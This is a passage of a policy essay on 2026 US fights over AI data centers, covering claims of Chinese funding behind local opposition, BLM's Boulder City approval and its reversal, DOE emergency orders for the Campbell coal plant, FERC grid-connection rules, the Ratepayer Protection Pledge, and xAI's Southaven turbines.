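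Lyman told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on September 15 that the network had affected 21 campaigns in 14 states and contributed to delays or reductions in $23.6 billion of proposed investment, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026). He said these campaigns had also contributed to ten moratoriums, one permanent ban, and four rejected or abandoned projects.

If all of that is right, it shows that a socialist party with a rich backer in Shanghai joined a lot of local fights. The claim that "China is paying" also requires proof that Singham's money went into these campaigns and that he was acting for the Chinese government. The $20 million doesn't prove either, and most of the fights over AI data centers began after it was given. When Smith told NOTUS that his committee had "tracked down Chinese money," he was treating the question about Singham as settled.

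A decent reply is that people who hide money don't leave receipts, which is a good reason to demand the records. Fox News reported in June that a federal grand jury was looking into Singham's funding of leftist groups. Prosecutors or the committee may yet find a payment or an instruction from Beijing, but neither has made one public so far.

### Where the opposition came from

Smith went further, saying of the opposition, "I absolutely believe it's sparked by foreign actors." But local opposition had begun before the posts that OpenAI and Linvill identified. The accounts OpenAI banned posted about data centers last winter, and the X posts Linvill found were from January. More than 300 people had come to the hearing on the Tucker County power plant the previous June. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that the Chinese operators were trying to interfere in a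 debate that "existed already" among Americans.

Even Lyman's figures leave most of the opposition unexplained. Rosen's article cites a Brookings Institution estimate from May that more than 100 local communities had passed moratoriums. If the Singham network had caused all ten on Lyman's list, about nine in ten would still need another explanation. The Washington Examiner's *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* calls the foreign operations "effective" and, as proof, gives the billions of dollars in projects that 142 activist groups across the country had blocked or delayed, counting every group whether or not it had foreign ties.

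Lyman himself claimed less than this. He told the subcommittee that there was a foreign campaign, but also that "Americans have genuine concerns about the data center buildout that need to be heard."

Rosen does respond to one of those concerns, the complaint about electricity bills. He cites the Electric Power Research Institute's conclusion that data centers caused average retail electricity rates to fall modestly from 2015 to 2024. A resident could dispute whether this applies to her own utility or to the much larger projects of 2026. But it is an equally good response whether or not China is behind the complaints.

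### What the accusation achieved

The claim that China was behind local opposition didn't protect Stratos, which O'Leary agreed to shrink less than a month after his Fox appearance. The county's moratorium followed within a week. New York imposed a statewide moratorium in July, as inquiries in Congress multiplied. The accusation did burden the groups under investigation, which have to answer letters and subpoenas whether or not anyone proves it.

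The claim was also useful to the people accused. Alliance for a Better Utah made a fundraising video that showed a hammer and sickle. KPCW's *Utahns sue O'Leary, Fox News over 'smear campaign'* (2026) reports that the opponents' lawsuit against O'Leary also names Fox News as a defendant. KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims* describes another suit.

Fox News's apology gave Chinese state media a true story to use. *Who got slapped in the face by Fox News' apology?* (2026), a *Global Times* editorial on People's Daily Online, presented the apology as a crack in the Western "information cocoon" around China. A state television report, carried by ifeng as *“抹黑”中国后，福克斯罕见道歉了* (2026), replayed the hosts' apologies and included a joke by Gabi Finlayson of Elevate Strategies, who asked someone to let Beijing know that her payments weren't coming through.

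Some people who want the data centers built thought the accusation was a mistake. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that America "desperately" needs them, and that pretending "AI anxiety is fake" was "the surest path to failure." Guthrie seems to have found that he couldn't rely on the accusation at home. E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* reported that he was under pressure over data centers in his own district in June, the month of his letter. He had questioned whether Congress needed new laws on data centers, but after Trump asked for a law to keep data centers' power costs off other customers' bills, he also joined House leaders in saying that Congress "must take action."

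## Federal permitting orders and the data center on public land at Boulder City, Nevada

Box Elder County had to consent before MIDA could take over the land for Stratos, but cities and counties have no such vote over federal land, which makes up more than 80 percent of Nevada. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages public land for the Interior Department, approved a data center within the limits of Boulder City, Nevada, without consulting the city. The bureau cited an order President Trump signed in July 2025 to speed up such projects. An Interior Department appeals board threw out the approval in October.

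### How the order works

The Trump administration published two documents on data center construction in July 2025. The AI Action Plan only makes recommendations, and its construction chapter cites the growth of China's grid as the reason for faster permits. Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed on July 23, gives instructions to federal agencies.

The order doesn't mention China. The White House promises in it to "vault the United States further into the lead" on technologies essential to national security. People who make the race argument usually warn that America could fall behind, but here the White House presents America as already ahead and aims to widen the gap. That makes it hard to say when the country would be far enough ahead to spend more time reviewing a permit.

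To count as a data center project under the order, a facility must need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. It then qualifies for special treatment if it meets any one of four tests:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of demand.
- It "protects national security," which the order doesn't define.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

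Any data center large enough to count automatically passes the second test. The other three tests matter mostly for projects that supply data centers, such as chip factories and power lines.

Much of the special treatment concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. A project with significant effects needs a long environmental impact statement. If significant effects are unlikely, or their significance is unknown, the agency can write a shorter environmental assessment. For kinds of work that normally have no significant effect, it can use a "categorical exclusion" and skip both documents.

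Trump gave agencies ten days to list their existing exclusions that could help data centers, and told the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to work with them on new ones. He also narrowed the circumstances that trigger a study. If federal loans, grants and tax breaks make up less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the money doesn't give them enough control over the project to require a study.

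The order also covers laws on air, water and wildlife. Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to develop or modify its rules to speed up permits, including on land the federal government doesn't own. Agencies are to consult wildlife officials about the next ten years of common construction work in a single consultation. The Interior and Energy departments are to offer sites on their land, and the Defense Department is to lease suitable land on military bases through competitive bidding.

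A president can't repeal NEPA by order, so all of this has to be "consistent with applicable law," a standard phrase that mattered a great deal in Boulder City.

### What agencies have done so far

The changes are at different stages. The Army Corps of Engineers has issued final nationwide permits that data center developers can use. These are standing approvals for work that fills small areas of wetland or stream. The public can comment when the Corps writes such a permit, but the individual projects that later rely on it have no public notice period.

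The EPA has proposed letting developers start some construction before they have an air permit, but the existing rules apply until the agency makes the change final. If the proposal becomes final, a state engineer could be reviewing the emissions of a plant whose owner has already spent a lot of money on the site. The engineer could still refuse the permit, but refusing would be harder.

The Interior Department changed its NEPA procedures in February 2026. The new rules give applicants more scope to prepare their own environmental documents, according to *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026), a note to energy companies from the law firm Beatty Wozniak.

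*Boulder City Council seeks to stop data center on BLM land* (Solis, 2026) reported that the Energy Department has identified four sites for large data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in Georgia. The Defense Department has offered land on military bases. The agencies still have to approve any project built on this land, and they have to comply with NEPA when they do.

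### Two applications for one data center

The developer in Boulder City is Townsite Solar 2, a subsidiary of the Houston hedge fund Skylar Capital Management. In 2023 BLM gave it permission to build a 19-megawatt solar farm with batteries on about 76 acres of desert in the Eldorado Valley. BLM held one public meeting, online, and wrote an environmental assessment. Nothing then happened on the site for about two years, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026), which the conservation group and the Sierra Club filed together.

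In November 2025 the company asked BLM to let it build a data center there instead, and BLM took no public comment on the request. Late that year the company also applied to Boulder City to put the data center on 88.5 acres of city land next door, where it held an option to lease land for another solar project. The city made the company restart the city's land process at "square one," the Boulder City Review reported, so that residents could comment on the new use. Residents commented at length, and on May 20 the planning commission voted 6 to 1 against the project.

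In June, Las Vegas Weekly's *Boulder City residents rally against data center* described the company's federal application as its fallback if the city council said no. City staff had asked BLM about the application several times. The city attorney, Brittany Walker, later said that BLM had answered their questions, but "we were not involved in a collaborative way." BLM approved the data center on June 26, and by July 7 the company had withdrawn its application to the city.

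Tray Abney, a lobbyist for the Nevada Data Center Alliance, told the Boulder City Review that any developer would be tempted by an easier path on the parcel next door. He also said that the public should have a say in what happens on public land, and that local governments were now "stuck with the data center that you say you didn't want" and got none of the benefits. The article, *Loophole lets data center evade public's scrutiny*, also reported that BLM officials had drafted a news release about the approval and then decided not to post it.

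### A data center approved as a solar farm

BLM used a "determination of NEPA adequacy," a document in which an agency concludes that an earlier study already covers a new proposal, instead of a categorical exclusion or a new assessment. The earlier study, from 2023, was about the solar farm. BLM found the data center "substantially the same" because it would have the same site, acreage, boundaries, roads and power corridor, and would take a similar time to build. It added that both projects were industrial and predominantly electrical. Bruce Sillitoe, who manages BLM's Las Vegas office, wrote that the public involvement in the earlier review was "adequate" for the new one.

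Some of this is reasonable, since the solar farm would have cleared nearly the same stretch of desert tortoise habitat and closed it to the public. Even Our Public Lands and Waters' *Bureau of Land Management Approves First-Ever AI Data Center on Public Lands* (2026), a furious post against the project, concedes this. Once running, the data center would use about 2,000 gallons of water a day, or a little over 2 acre-feet a year, which is within the range BLM had studied for the solar farm.

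But unlike a solar farm, which produces electricity, this data center would consume up to 167 megawatts, more than three times Boulder City's peak demand. Its backup generators, which would burn biodiesel or natural gas, could supply all 167 megawatts in an emergency. BLM acknowledged that the data center posed a larger fire risk than solar panels but said the surrounding desert has little vegetation to burn.

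Estimates of the water needed to build the data center differ by a factor of several hundred. The environmental groups read the plan as calling for 500,000 gallons a day, or more than 560 acre-feet over a year of construction. That is 22 times the 25 acre-feet that the solar farm's assessment allowed for keeping down dust. Solis, citing BLM, gives 500,000 gallons for the whole construction phase, far less than the solar farm needed. A new environmental assessment with a comment period would probably have exposed the confusion before BLM approved anything.

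The Bureau of Land Management's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* gives little explanation of why the country needed this particular data center. Its stated reason is that the approval "supports federal efforts to accelerate permitting" and is consistent with Trump's order. That reason is nearly circular, since the bureau approved the project quickly because the president had told agencies to do so for such projects. The notice adds a sentence about innovation and future economic growth but doesn't mention China or any other rival.

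The developer came closer to the race argument when it wrote in its plan that no other industrialized country needed AI as much as America did, and that building AI infrastructure was a top government priority. Neither claim is specific to the Eldorado Valley.

### What the city had left

The approval took away the city's power to reject the data center or accept it on its own terms. Losing the chance to accept it seems to have bothered some officials more. "We didn't have a chance to say yes," Mayor Joe Hardy said at the council's July 14 meeting, according to The Nevada Independent's *Expletives, fear and anger*. On city land, the data center would have brought Boulder City about $2.3 million a year in rent and taxes. The last rent payment BLM had disclosed for the federal parcel, in 2023, was $1,207.67.

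Walker told the council that the city could still pass zoning rules on noise, design and setbacks, because the land is inside city limits. Those rules could make a data center quieter or move it back from a road, but they would not let the city decide whether one could be built there.

City officials also said the site would draw on local utilities and emergency services, and that BLM hadn't consulted them about either, KISU (2026) reported. Their claim about utilities is better supported for water than for electricity, which the project documents have the data center buying elsewhere through a nearby substation. The developer planned to get water for dust control from the city's wastewater treatment plant, although it's unclear whether the city had agreed to supply it.

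Nevada had granted Townsite Solar 2 a tax break for a solar project on land leased from the city. *Governor Lombardo Responds to Rep. Titus Letter on Boulder City Data Center*, from the Nevada Governor's Office, explains that the company couldn't transfer the tax break to a data center.

### The objections

Dina Titus, the Democrat who represents Boulder City in Congress, wrote to BLM's director on July 8 to ask what public consultation had taken place before the approval, and whether BLM would hold hearings before issuing a "notice to proceed," the further permission the company needed to go ahead (Titus, 2026). She wanted regulators to address water, heat and the power grid in public, so that residents could judge whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. The race argument's fourth premise requires that comparison, and BLM had made its decision without giving residents a chance to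 take part.

Six days later dozens of people spoke at the council meeting, according to the Boulder City Review's *City to appeal BLM's data center plan*. They called the approval "a surprise attack" and worried about water, noise, generator fumes, heat and the value of their homes. Grant Turner, a restaurant owner, told the council that the developer had never negotiated in good faith and "had a gun to our head at all times." Some fears had no evidence behind them, such as that the data center would spy on the town. Others concerned evaporative cooling, which the regional water authority bans and the developer didn't plan to use.

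The council voted unanimously to appeal. It objected to both the missing review and the missing revenue. The revenue complaint is awkward because the council would have received the $2.3 million only if it had leased the land after its own planning commission had voted against the project.

### The appeals board's ruling

The appeals went to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges within the Interior Department, which includes BLM. Most of the board's cases take about two years. Patrick Donnelly of the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that appealed, called the board "a graveyard" and didn't think it would grant a stay, an order stopping construction during the appeal.

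It granted one on September 1, about ten weeks after the approval. Judge David Gunter wrote that the two projects were "fundamentally dissimilar in ways that affect the environment," and that no BLM document had ever analyzed the environmental harm of a data center. Beatty Wozniak explains that he also faulted BLM for describing both projects as taking "12 to 18 months" to build, which hid a 50 percent increase, since the solar farm would have taken 12 months and the data center 18.

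In 2004, in Pennaco Energy, a federal appeals court upheld the same board's rejection of a similar shortcut. BLM had relied on an old study of oil and gas drilling to approve a newer way of extracting gas that had different and greater effects. If that study didn't cover another kind of gas well, it's hard to see how a study of solar panels could cover a data center.

According to Beatty Wozniak, the board weighed the government's AI infrastructure priority and then applied the same NEPA standard that it applies to pipelines and oil wells. This is one of the few decisions in which somebody with the power to rule considered the national case for AI construction and explained the outcome. The priority did not prevail because the board had to decide whether BLM had studied the data center, and the importance of data centers to the country has no bearing on that.

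The developer argued that a stay would "materially damage the perception of this project in the market" and might lead it to abandon the site. Gunter thought the city's possible loss of revenue outweighed a temporary delay. That part of the ruling is less convincing than the rest, for the reason given above about the planning commission's vote.

In October the board rejected the approval altogether. BLM must now do a separate environmental review and approve the project again before it can go ahead, according to News From The States' *Data center project proposed on federal land gets sent back to square* (2026).

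### Was the shortcut worth taking?

The best argument for BLM's shortcut, which doesn't depend on competition with China, is that the government had already studied the parcel and decided that industry could use it. A second study would have repeated much of the first, including the part about tortoises, and delayed a company that had money to spend. If America needs many data centers soon, repeating studies seems a poor use of time.

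That argument supports a shorter study that reuses the old findings about soil and wildlife, but it doesn't support skipping the generators, power demand and noise, which were new. BLM could have written an assessment limited mostly to those new subjects and asked for comments on it.

An environmental assessment probably wouldn't have taken very long. Since 2023 federal law has generally given agencies a year to finish one. If BLM had started when the company applied in November 2025, the assessment would have been due around the November 2026 election. Opponents might still have appealed, but without their best argument. Instead, BLM has to start the review now, so the attempt to save time seems to have caused a delay at this site.

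The country also had little at stake. The data center's 167 megawatts equal about 2 percent of the capacity of the power plant planned for Stratos. The earlier federal permit for the same parcel had gone unused for two years, so a lack of federal permission had not kept the company from building there.

Supporters of the order could fairly reply that one small project is the wrong test, because the point was to set a pattern. BLM told Solis that this was the only data center right-of-way it had approved, and the developer wrote of "paving the way" for similar projects nearby. Opponents feared that more projects would follow. Mike Ford, who spent 25 years at BLM, called the approval "unprecedented in my personal experience." On December 2, KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) still described the site as a possible precedent for public land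 elsewhere. So far, the project has established that an old solar study is not an adequate basis for approving a data center.

### What could happen next

After the stay, the developer said it respected the board's decision and would conduct "a comprehensive environmental review." It also promised to keep talking to the city.

On November 3, Boulder City voters rejected a proposal to allow data centers on about 14,000 acres of city land in the same valley, with nearly 71 percent against (Heath 2026, *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?*). The federal parcel wasn't on the ballot, and the result doesn't bind BLM.

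NEPA also lets BLM approve a project over local opposition, once the agency has studied the project's effects and told the public about them. Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, said in the Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land* that BLM could supplement the assessment, take another round of comments and "then go forward regardless of local opposition." Residents would then at least know how much water the construction would use and what the generators would emit. The city would still have only its rules on noise, design and setbacks, and would not have the lease.

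## Emergency orders for power plants and faster grid connection

The Bureau of Land Management tried to speed up one data center by reusing an old study. The Energy Department has acted on a larger scale, ordering old power plants to stay open and asking federal regulators to take charge of how data centers connect to the grid. Residents mainly object that both measures will make them pay for someone else's data center through their electricity bills.

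### How AI entered energy policy

Donald Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In Executive Order 14156, he wrote that new technology would soon need much more power and that America needed a reliable supply to stay at the forefront of innovation. He mentioned hostile foreign actors only for attacking energy infrastructure and manipulating fuel markets. In April he signed another order that named AI data centers as a cause of surging electricity demand and directed the Energy Department to study whether the grid could meet it. He signed orders to help the coal industry on the same day.

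The department's study, the *Resource Adequacy Report*, warned in July 2025 that if America failed to power the data centers it needed to win the "AI arms race," adversary nations could end up controlling digital infrastructure. In September the department started Speed to Power, a program that asks companies which large power plants and transmission lines the government could help them build faster. Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented the program, which gave the department no new legal powers, as a way to win the AI race.

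### The forecast of 800 hours of outages

The July report's headline was that blackouts could become 100 times more common by 2030. The department's model counts the hours in a year when demand somewhere exceeds supply. The department estimated about 8 such hours a year at the time and about 817 in 2030. An hour counts even if the shortfall is small, so this doesn't mean that a typical home would lose power for 817 hours.

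The forecast depends mostly on three assumptions:

- Data centers add about 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030, and other users add about as much again.
- Owners close 104 gigawatts of plants that can run on demand, mostly coal.
- Companies build few new plants after 2026 beyond those already far along in planning.

Critics objected to the department counting closures that owners had only announced while leaving out most new plants at a similarly early stage. Utilities can postpone a closure if a shortage looks likely, and grid operators can pay a plant to stay open. Data centers also can't connect without power, so if supply fell short, some of the demand in the model would not appear.

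The report is still useful as a warning about what happens if demand grows and nobody responds. It also gives some support for keeping old plants open, because closures account for about two-thirds of the modeled increase in outages. But outages still rose more than thirtyfold when the department ran the model without closures, so keeping every old plant running would not be enough.

### Seven orders for one coal plant

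The J.H. Campbell plant in West Olive, Michigan, can generate 1,420 megawatts. Its main owner, the utility Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant fifteen years early and later set the date at May 31, 2025. The company bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant to help replace Campbell. Michigan's utility commission and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in 15 states, both approved the plan.

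On May 23, 2025, eight days before the closing date, Wright ordered the plant to stay available. He used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary make a power plant run in an emergency. An order that may conflict with environmental rules can last only 90 days, but the secretary can renew it, and Wright has done so six times. The dates below come mostly from two Department of Energy documents, *Order No. 202-26-39*, the sixth order, and *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

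| Order | Issued | Kept the plant open until |
|---|---|---|
| First | May 23, 2025 | August 21, 2025 |
| Second | August 20, 2025 | November 19, 2025 |
| Third | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
| Fourth | February 2026 | May 18, 2026 |
| Fifth | May 18, 2026 | August 16, 2026 |
| Sixth | August 14, 2026 | November 14, 2026 |
| Seventh | November 13, 2026 | February 12, 2027 |

During 2026 the department issued similar orders for aging units in Colorado, Florida, Indiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania and Washington State. It also issued emergency orders of a more familiar kind. In May, for example, PJM, the grid operator for much of the region between New Jersey and Illinois, asked for permission to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites, and the department issued a three-day order.

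### The reasons in the orders and the reasons in public

Wright does not mention China in the sixth Campbell order. He finds that part of MISO's region faces an emergency because of "a sudden increase in demand or a shortage" of electricity or power plants. The finding in the fourth order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-16*, was based on shortage and unspecified "other causes," so rising demand had become one of the legal grounds by August.

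Wright does discuss AI at some length. He quotes the July report's warning that the grid will be unable to meet demand from factories and AI data centers, but stops just before the sentence about the AI arms race. He also quotes a memo in which Trump calls coal power essential to national defense, partly because AI needs so much electricity. Section 202(c) has a separate ground for wartime, which Wright did not use.

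To illustrate the growth of data centers, he oddly cites a list of more than twenty AI companies in Michigan, though an AI company may need no more power than an ordinary office. A better example is Consumers Energy itself, which has agreed to supply a gigawatt to one planned hyperscale data center and is in talks to supply several more gigawatts.

Wright had a stronger case in the winter of 2026. On January 24, during Winter Storm Fern, MISO declared the second of its three levels of energy emergency. At the third, an operator may have to cut off customers' power. Campbell ran at more than 650 megawatts every day before and during the storm, according to a department statement reported by the American Public Power Association. Wright also points out in a footnote that a closed coal plant is very hard to reopen, so closing Campbell would be a mistake that is hard to correct.

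That a plant runs doesn't show there would have been blackouts without it. In his order, Wright calls Campbell's output in early 2026 "vital." From January through May it averaged about 395 megawatts, or 28 percent of what the plant can produce. The order also cites the reliability body NERC, which rated MISO's region at normal risk for the winter of 2026 and at high risk over the next five years. A five-year risk is a good reason to build power plants, and Michigan and MISO have procedures for that.

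The department is less careful in its publicity. Wright said in November that keeping plants like Campbell available had "prevented blackouts and likely saved lives," according to Headwaters Wire's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant available to meet emergency through February* (2026). The accompanying press release, the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), adds that the order "reduces energy costs for Americans." In speeches Wright has compared AI to the Manhattan Project and said America must win. The race with China is prominent in the politics of these orders, but he didn't use it as the legal ground for any decision about Campbell. The administration also wanted to save coal plants for their own sake, and would quite possibly have kept this one open even if nobody had been building data centers.

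### What counts as an emergency

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations sued over the first order. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, and two prominent energy economists, Joskow and Schmalensee (2025), supported the challengers in *Brief of the Niskanen Center*, which describes how states and grid operators already plan for enough supply. Other governors also objected, including Evers (2026) of Wisconsin, who wrote to Wright that the orders were "a misuse of your emergency order authority."

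At the hearing in May 2026, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked the government's lawyer whether the secretary's authority had any limits, and Michigan's lawyer faced a question about climate change, according to Inside Climate News. The climate example is awkward for the government because, if a risk several years away counts as an emergency, a later secretary worried about the climate could use the same section to keep a different set of plants running.

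The D.C. Circuit ruled 3 to 0 for the states on September 11 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Pillard wrote that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity, and that the risk must call for "immediate action by DOE in particular," rather than by the states.

She based that test partly on the order of the statute's subsections. Section 202(a) helps utilities plan together voluntarily. Section 202(b) lets federal regulators order a connection or sale when a state or utility asks. Section 202(c) comes last and is the only one of the three that lets the federal government act without a request, so Pillard concluded that Congress meant it as a last resort. She also relied on nearly a century of states deciding which power plants to build and close. She wrote that the department's reading would let it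 "pick its preferred power sources" in any state. The state and MISO had already studied Campbell's closure and found that the replacements would more than make up for it.

*Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026) describes the ruling as the first defeat for the administration's series of coal plant orders. The ruling had little effect on the plant. Earthjustice's brief for the environmental groups shows that the case covered only the May 2025 order and the department's refusals to reconsider it. That order had expired more than a year before the ruling. Because each order lasts 90 days and a lawsuit takes far longer, the department can issue several more orders before a court rules on the first.

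Wright issued the seventh order two months after losing in court. Bridge Michigan's *Defying court order, Trump admin again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026) described this as defiance, but the court had struck down a different order. The new one might meet the court's test if Wright could show an immediate danger that Michigan and MISO couldn't handle. According to Dwyer's *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms* (2026), the order cites the previous winter's storms. Storms in January 2026 are evidence that a bad winter is possible, but not that the states can't prepare for the next one.

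A group of states led by West Virginia asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had limited the department "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). West Virginia, which had already taken zoning power away from its own counties, was now defending federal power over the states. In December the court denied the department a rehearing, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Federal Court Denies DOE Rehearing on Campbell Coal Plant Order* (2026).

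### Who pays for Campbell

Consumers Energy had expected that its plan to close the Campbell plant would help save customers $600 million through 2040. By November 2026 it had instead spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). That is roughly $550,000 a day, fairly close to the $600,000 that Earthjustice attributed to the company in May.

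The net cost, after subtracting what the plant earns from selling electricity, is less certain. *DOE Reups Campbell Coal Plant Emergency Ops; Losses Top $135M* (Cook, 2026) reported in February that losses had topped $135 million. Yet at the May hearing the company's lawyer put the net cost so far at $43 million, according to Canary Media, while Michigan and the environmental groups estimated much more. The plant probably earned well during the January storms, when prices rise, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

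Customers will pay most of the cost, whatever the total. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order on Complaint* (2025) granted Consumers Energy's request to spread the cost through MISO's regional charges. People in Illinois and Minnesota therefore help pay for a Michigan plant, which gave those states a reason to sue. Consumers Energy joined the case mainly to protect its right to recover the money.

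Customers are also, in a sense, paying twice. Wright wrote in the August order that Campbell "shall not be considered a capacity resource," so it doesn't count toward the reserves that utilities must line up in advance. Customers still have to pay for other plants to fill those reserves.

### Who connects data centers to the grid

Connecting a new data center to the grid requires studies, approvals and often new equipment. Utilities normally arrange this under state rules. On October 23, 2025, Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to take charge of connections to the interstate transmission system for users of more than 20 megawatts. FERC is independent, but the energy secretary can propose a rule and set a deadline for acting on it. Wright asked for a final decision by April 30, 2026.

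Under Wright's proposal, large users would follow standard national procedures and pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they needed. Those that agreed to cut their power use when supplies were short, or brought their own power plant, would get a faster study. Wright gave AI innovation and domestic manufacturing as reasons for the hurry.

State regulators replied that a data center is a retail customer, and that the Federal Power Act leaves retail customers to the states. Many utilities, which deal with state commissions on almost everything else, took a similar view. Wright maintained that he was not interfering with retail sales or the siting of power plants. That distinction is real but small, because if Washington sets the terms on which a data center connects to the grid, a state has less room to insist that its own terms be met first.

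FERC acted on June 18, seven weeks after the deadline, and did less than the administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). It ordered six of the largest grid operators to speed up their procedures for connecting data centers (PYMNTS, 2026, *FERC Orders Grid Operators to Fast-Track Data Center Connections*). The Energy Department still applauded the decision. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems, and he called this "a statement of duty" and not a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

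In October FERC itself used the states' argument. PJM had proposed to cut power at times to large users that didn't bring new power plants to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The plan might have protected households from shortages caused by data centers, so respecting state authority doesn't always help the people who object to data centers.

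When the operators filed their answers to the June orders in November, more than a year after Wright's request, they were still proposing new procedures. PJM proposed to study new users and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators' proposals covered flexible power use, rules for users that bring their own supply, and clearer information about costs, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

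### How a data center raises other people's bills

A hypothetical region has 500,000 households and a peak demand of 1,000 megawatts. If a data center that needs 100 megawatts moves in, it accounts for one-eleventh of the new total, and three costs change.

The region buys its power plant capacity at auction, where every plant gets the price of the most expensive one needed. The price had been $50,000 per megawatt a year. The extra demand requires a more expensive plant, which raises the price for everybody to $80,000. The region also spends $110 million a year on its existing grid and now has to spend $22 million more on a line and substation for the data center. It divides both grid costs by peak demand.

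| Yearly cost to the households | Before | After | Change per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant capacity | $50 million | $80 million | +$60 |
| Existing grid | $110 million | $100 million | −$20 |
| New line and substation | $0 | $20 million | +$40 |
| Total | $160 million | $200 million | +$80 |

The data center pays the same rates as everyone else, and each household still pays $80 a year more. If it paid for its whole line, the increase would fall to $40. If it also brought enough new supply to keep the auction price at $50,000, bills would drop by $20, because it would be sharing the cost of the old grid. So both sides of the argument about bills can be right, depending on the terms. (There is a further risk that the data center closes early and leaves the households paying for its line.)

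In PJM, the price of capacity rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed some $9.3 billion of that year's cost to existing and expected data centers. Rising auction prices were a real problem, even though the ChatGPT users whom OpenAI banned had made comic strips about auctions of this kind.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

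The administration made concessions on electricity bills. In January 2026, when polls showed that voters were worried about their bills, Trump said he didn't want Americans to pay more for electricity because of data centers. On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the new power supply their data centers need, and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades and for any capacity reserved for them, even if they don't use it.

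In the example, that covers the new line, the auction price and the risk of an early closure, so it answers the objection directly. Trump accepted that households shouldn't pay the $80 a year, even though the race argument's fourth premise implies that it's a fair price for staying ahead of China. This objection was unusually easy to concede because it is about money, and the companies have plenty.

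The pledge is much weaker as law. It carries no penalty, and a household whose bill goes up can't sue a signer for breaking it. It also doesn't say how to calculate a data center's full cost, the subject of most disputes. For instance, a company could buy power from an existing plant and count it as supply, while the auction price went up anyway. Many developers are not among the seven signers.

A company's contract with its utility and the rates that a state commission approves are binding. In 2025 Ohio's regulators required new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they had requested, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. Other states have also adopted special rates for large users, and Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* includes an article on how these rates have multiplied. A signer that refused to pay them would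 be breaking an enforceable rule as well as its promise at the White House.

Trump later asked Congress for a law to keep data centers' power costs off other people's bills, which suggests the pledge hadn't settled the matter. A signer can also keep its promise by running its own gas turbines beside the data center, which protects distant customers' bills but exposes neighbors to the exhaust.

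## The Southaven gas turbines and the national security defense in court

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, powers a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines that it installed without air permits across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act. The Justice Department asked a federal judge to end the suit, saying it threatened national security because the military uses Grok, xAI's chatbot. Judge Debra Brown refused in October. She found the security claim irrelevant to whether the government had the power to end the suit, so she didn't decide whether the claim was true.

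### A power plant on trailers

Some developers of hyperscale data centers now build their own power supply instead of waiting for the grid (Coleman, *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*, 2026). xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed 27 turbines in Southaven between August and December 2025 to power Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis. The NAACP put the turbines' capacity at 495 megawatts or more, enough to power 400,000 homes.

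xAI kept adding turbines after February 13, when the NAACP gave formal notice that it planned to sue. Utility Dive, citing WIRED's reporting on the state regulator's internal emails, reported 46 turbines by early May. Gizmodo reported 57 by mid-May, and *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) reported 69 in October.

The plaintiffs' lawyers have estimated how much the plant could emit in a year. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* gives the figures for 27 turbines, and its *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI* gives those for 59, the number in June.

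| Pollutant | 27 turbines | 59 turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides, which form smog | 1,700 tons | 5,300 tons |
| Fine particulate matter | 180 tons | 433 tons |
| Formaldehyde | 19 tons | 47 tons |

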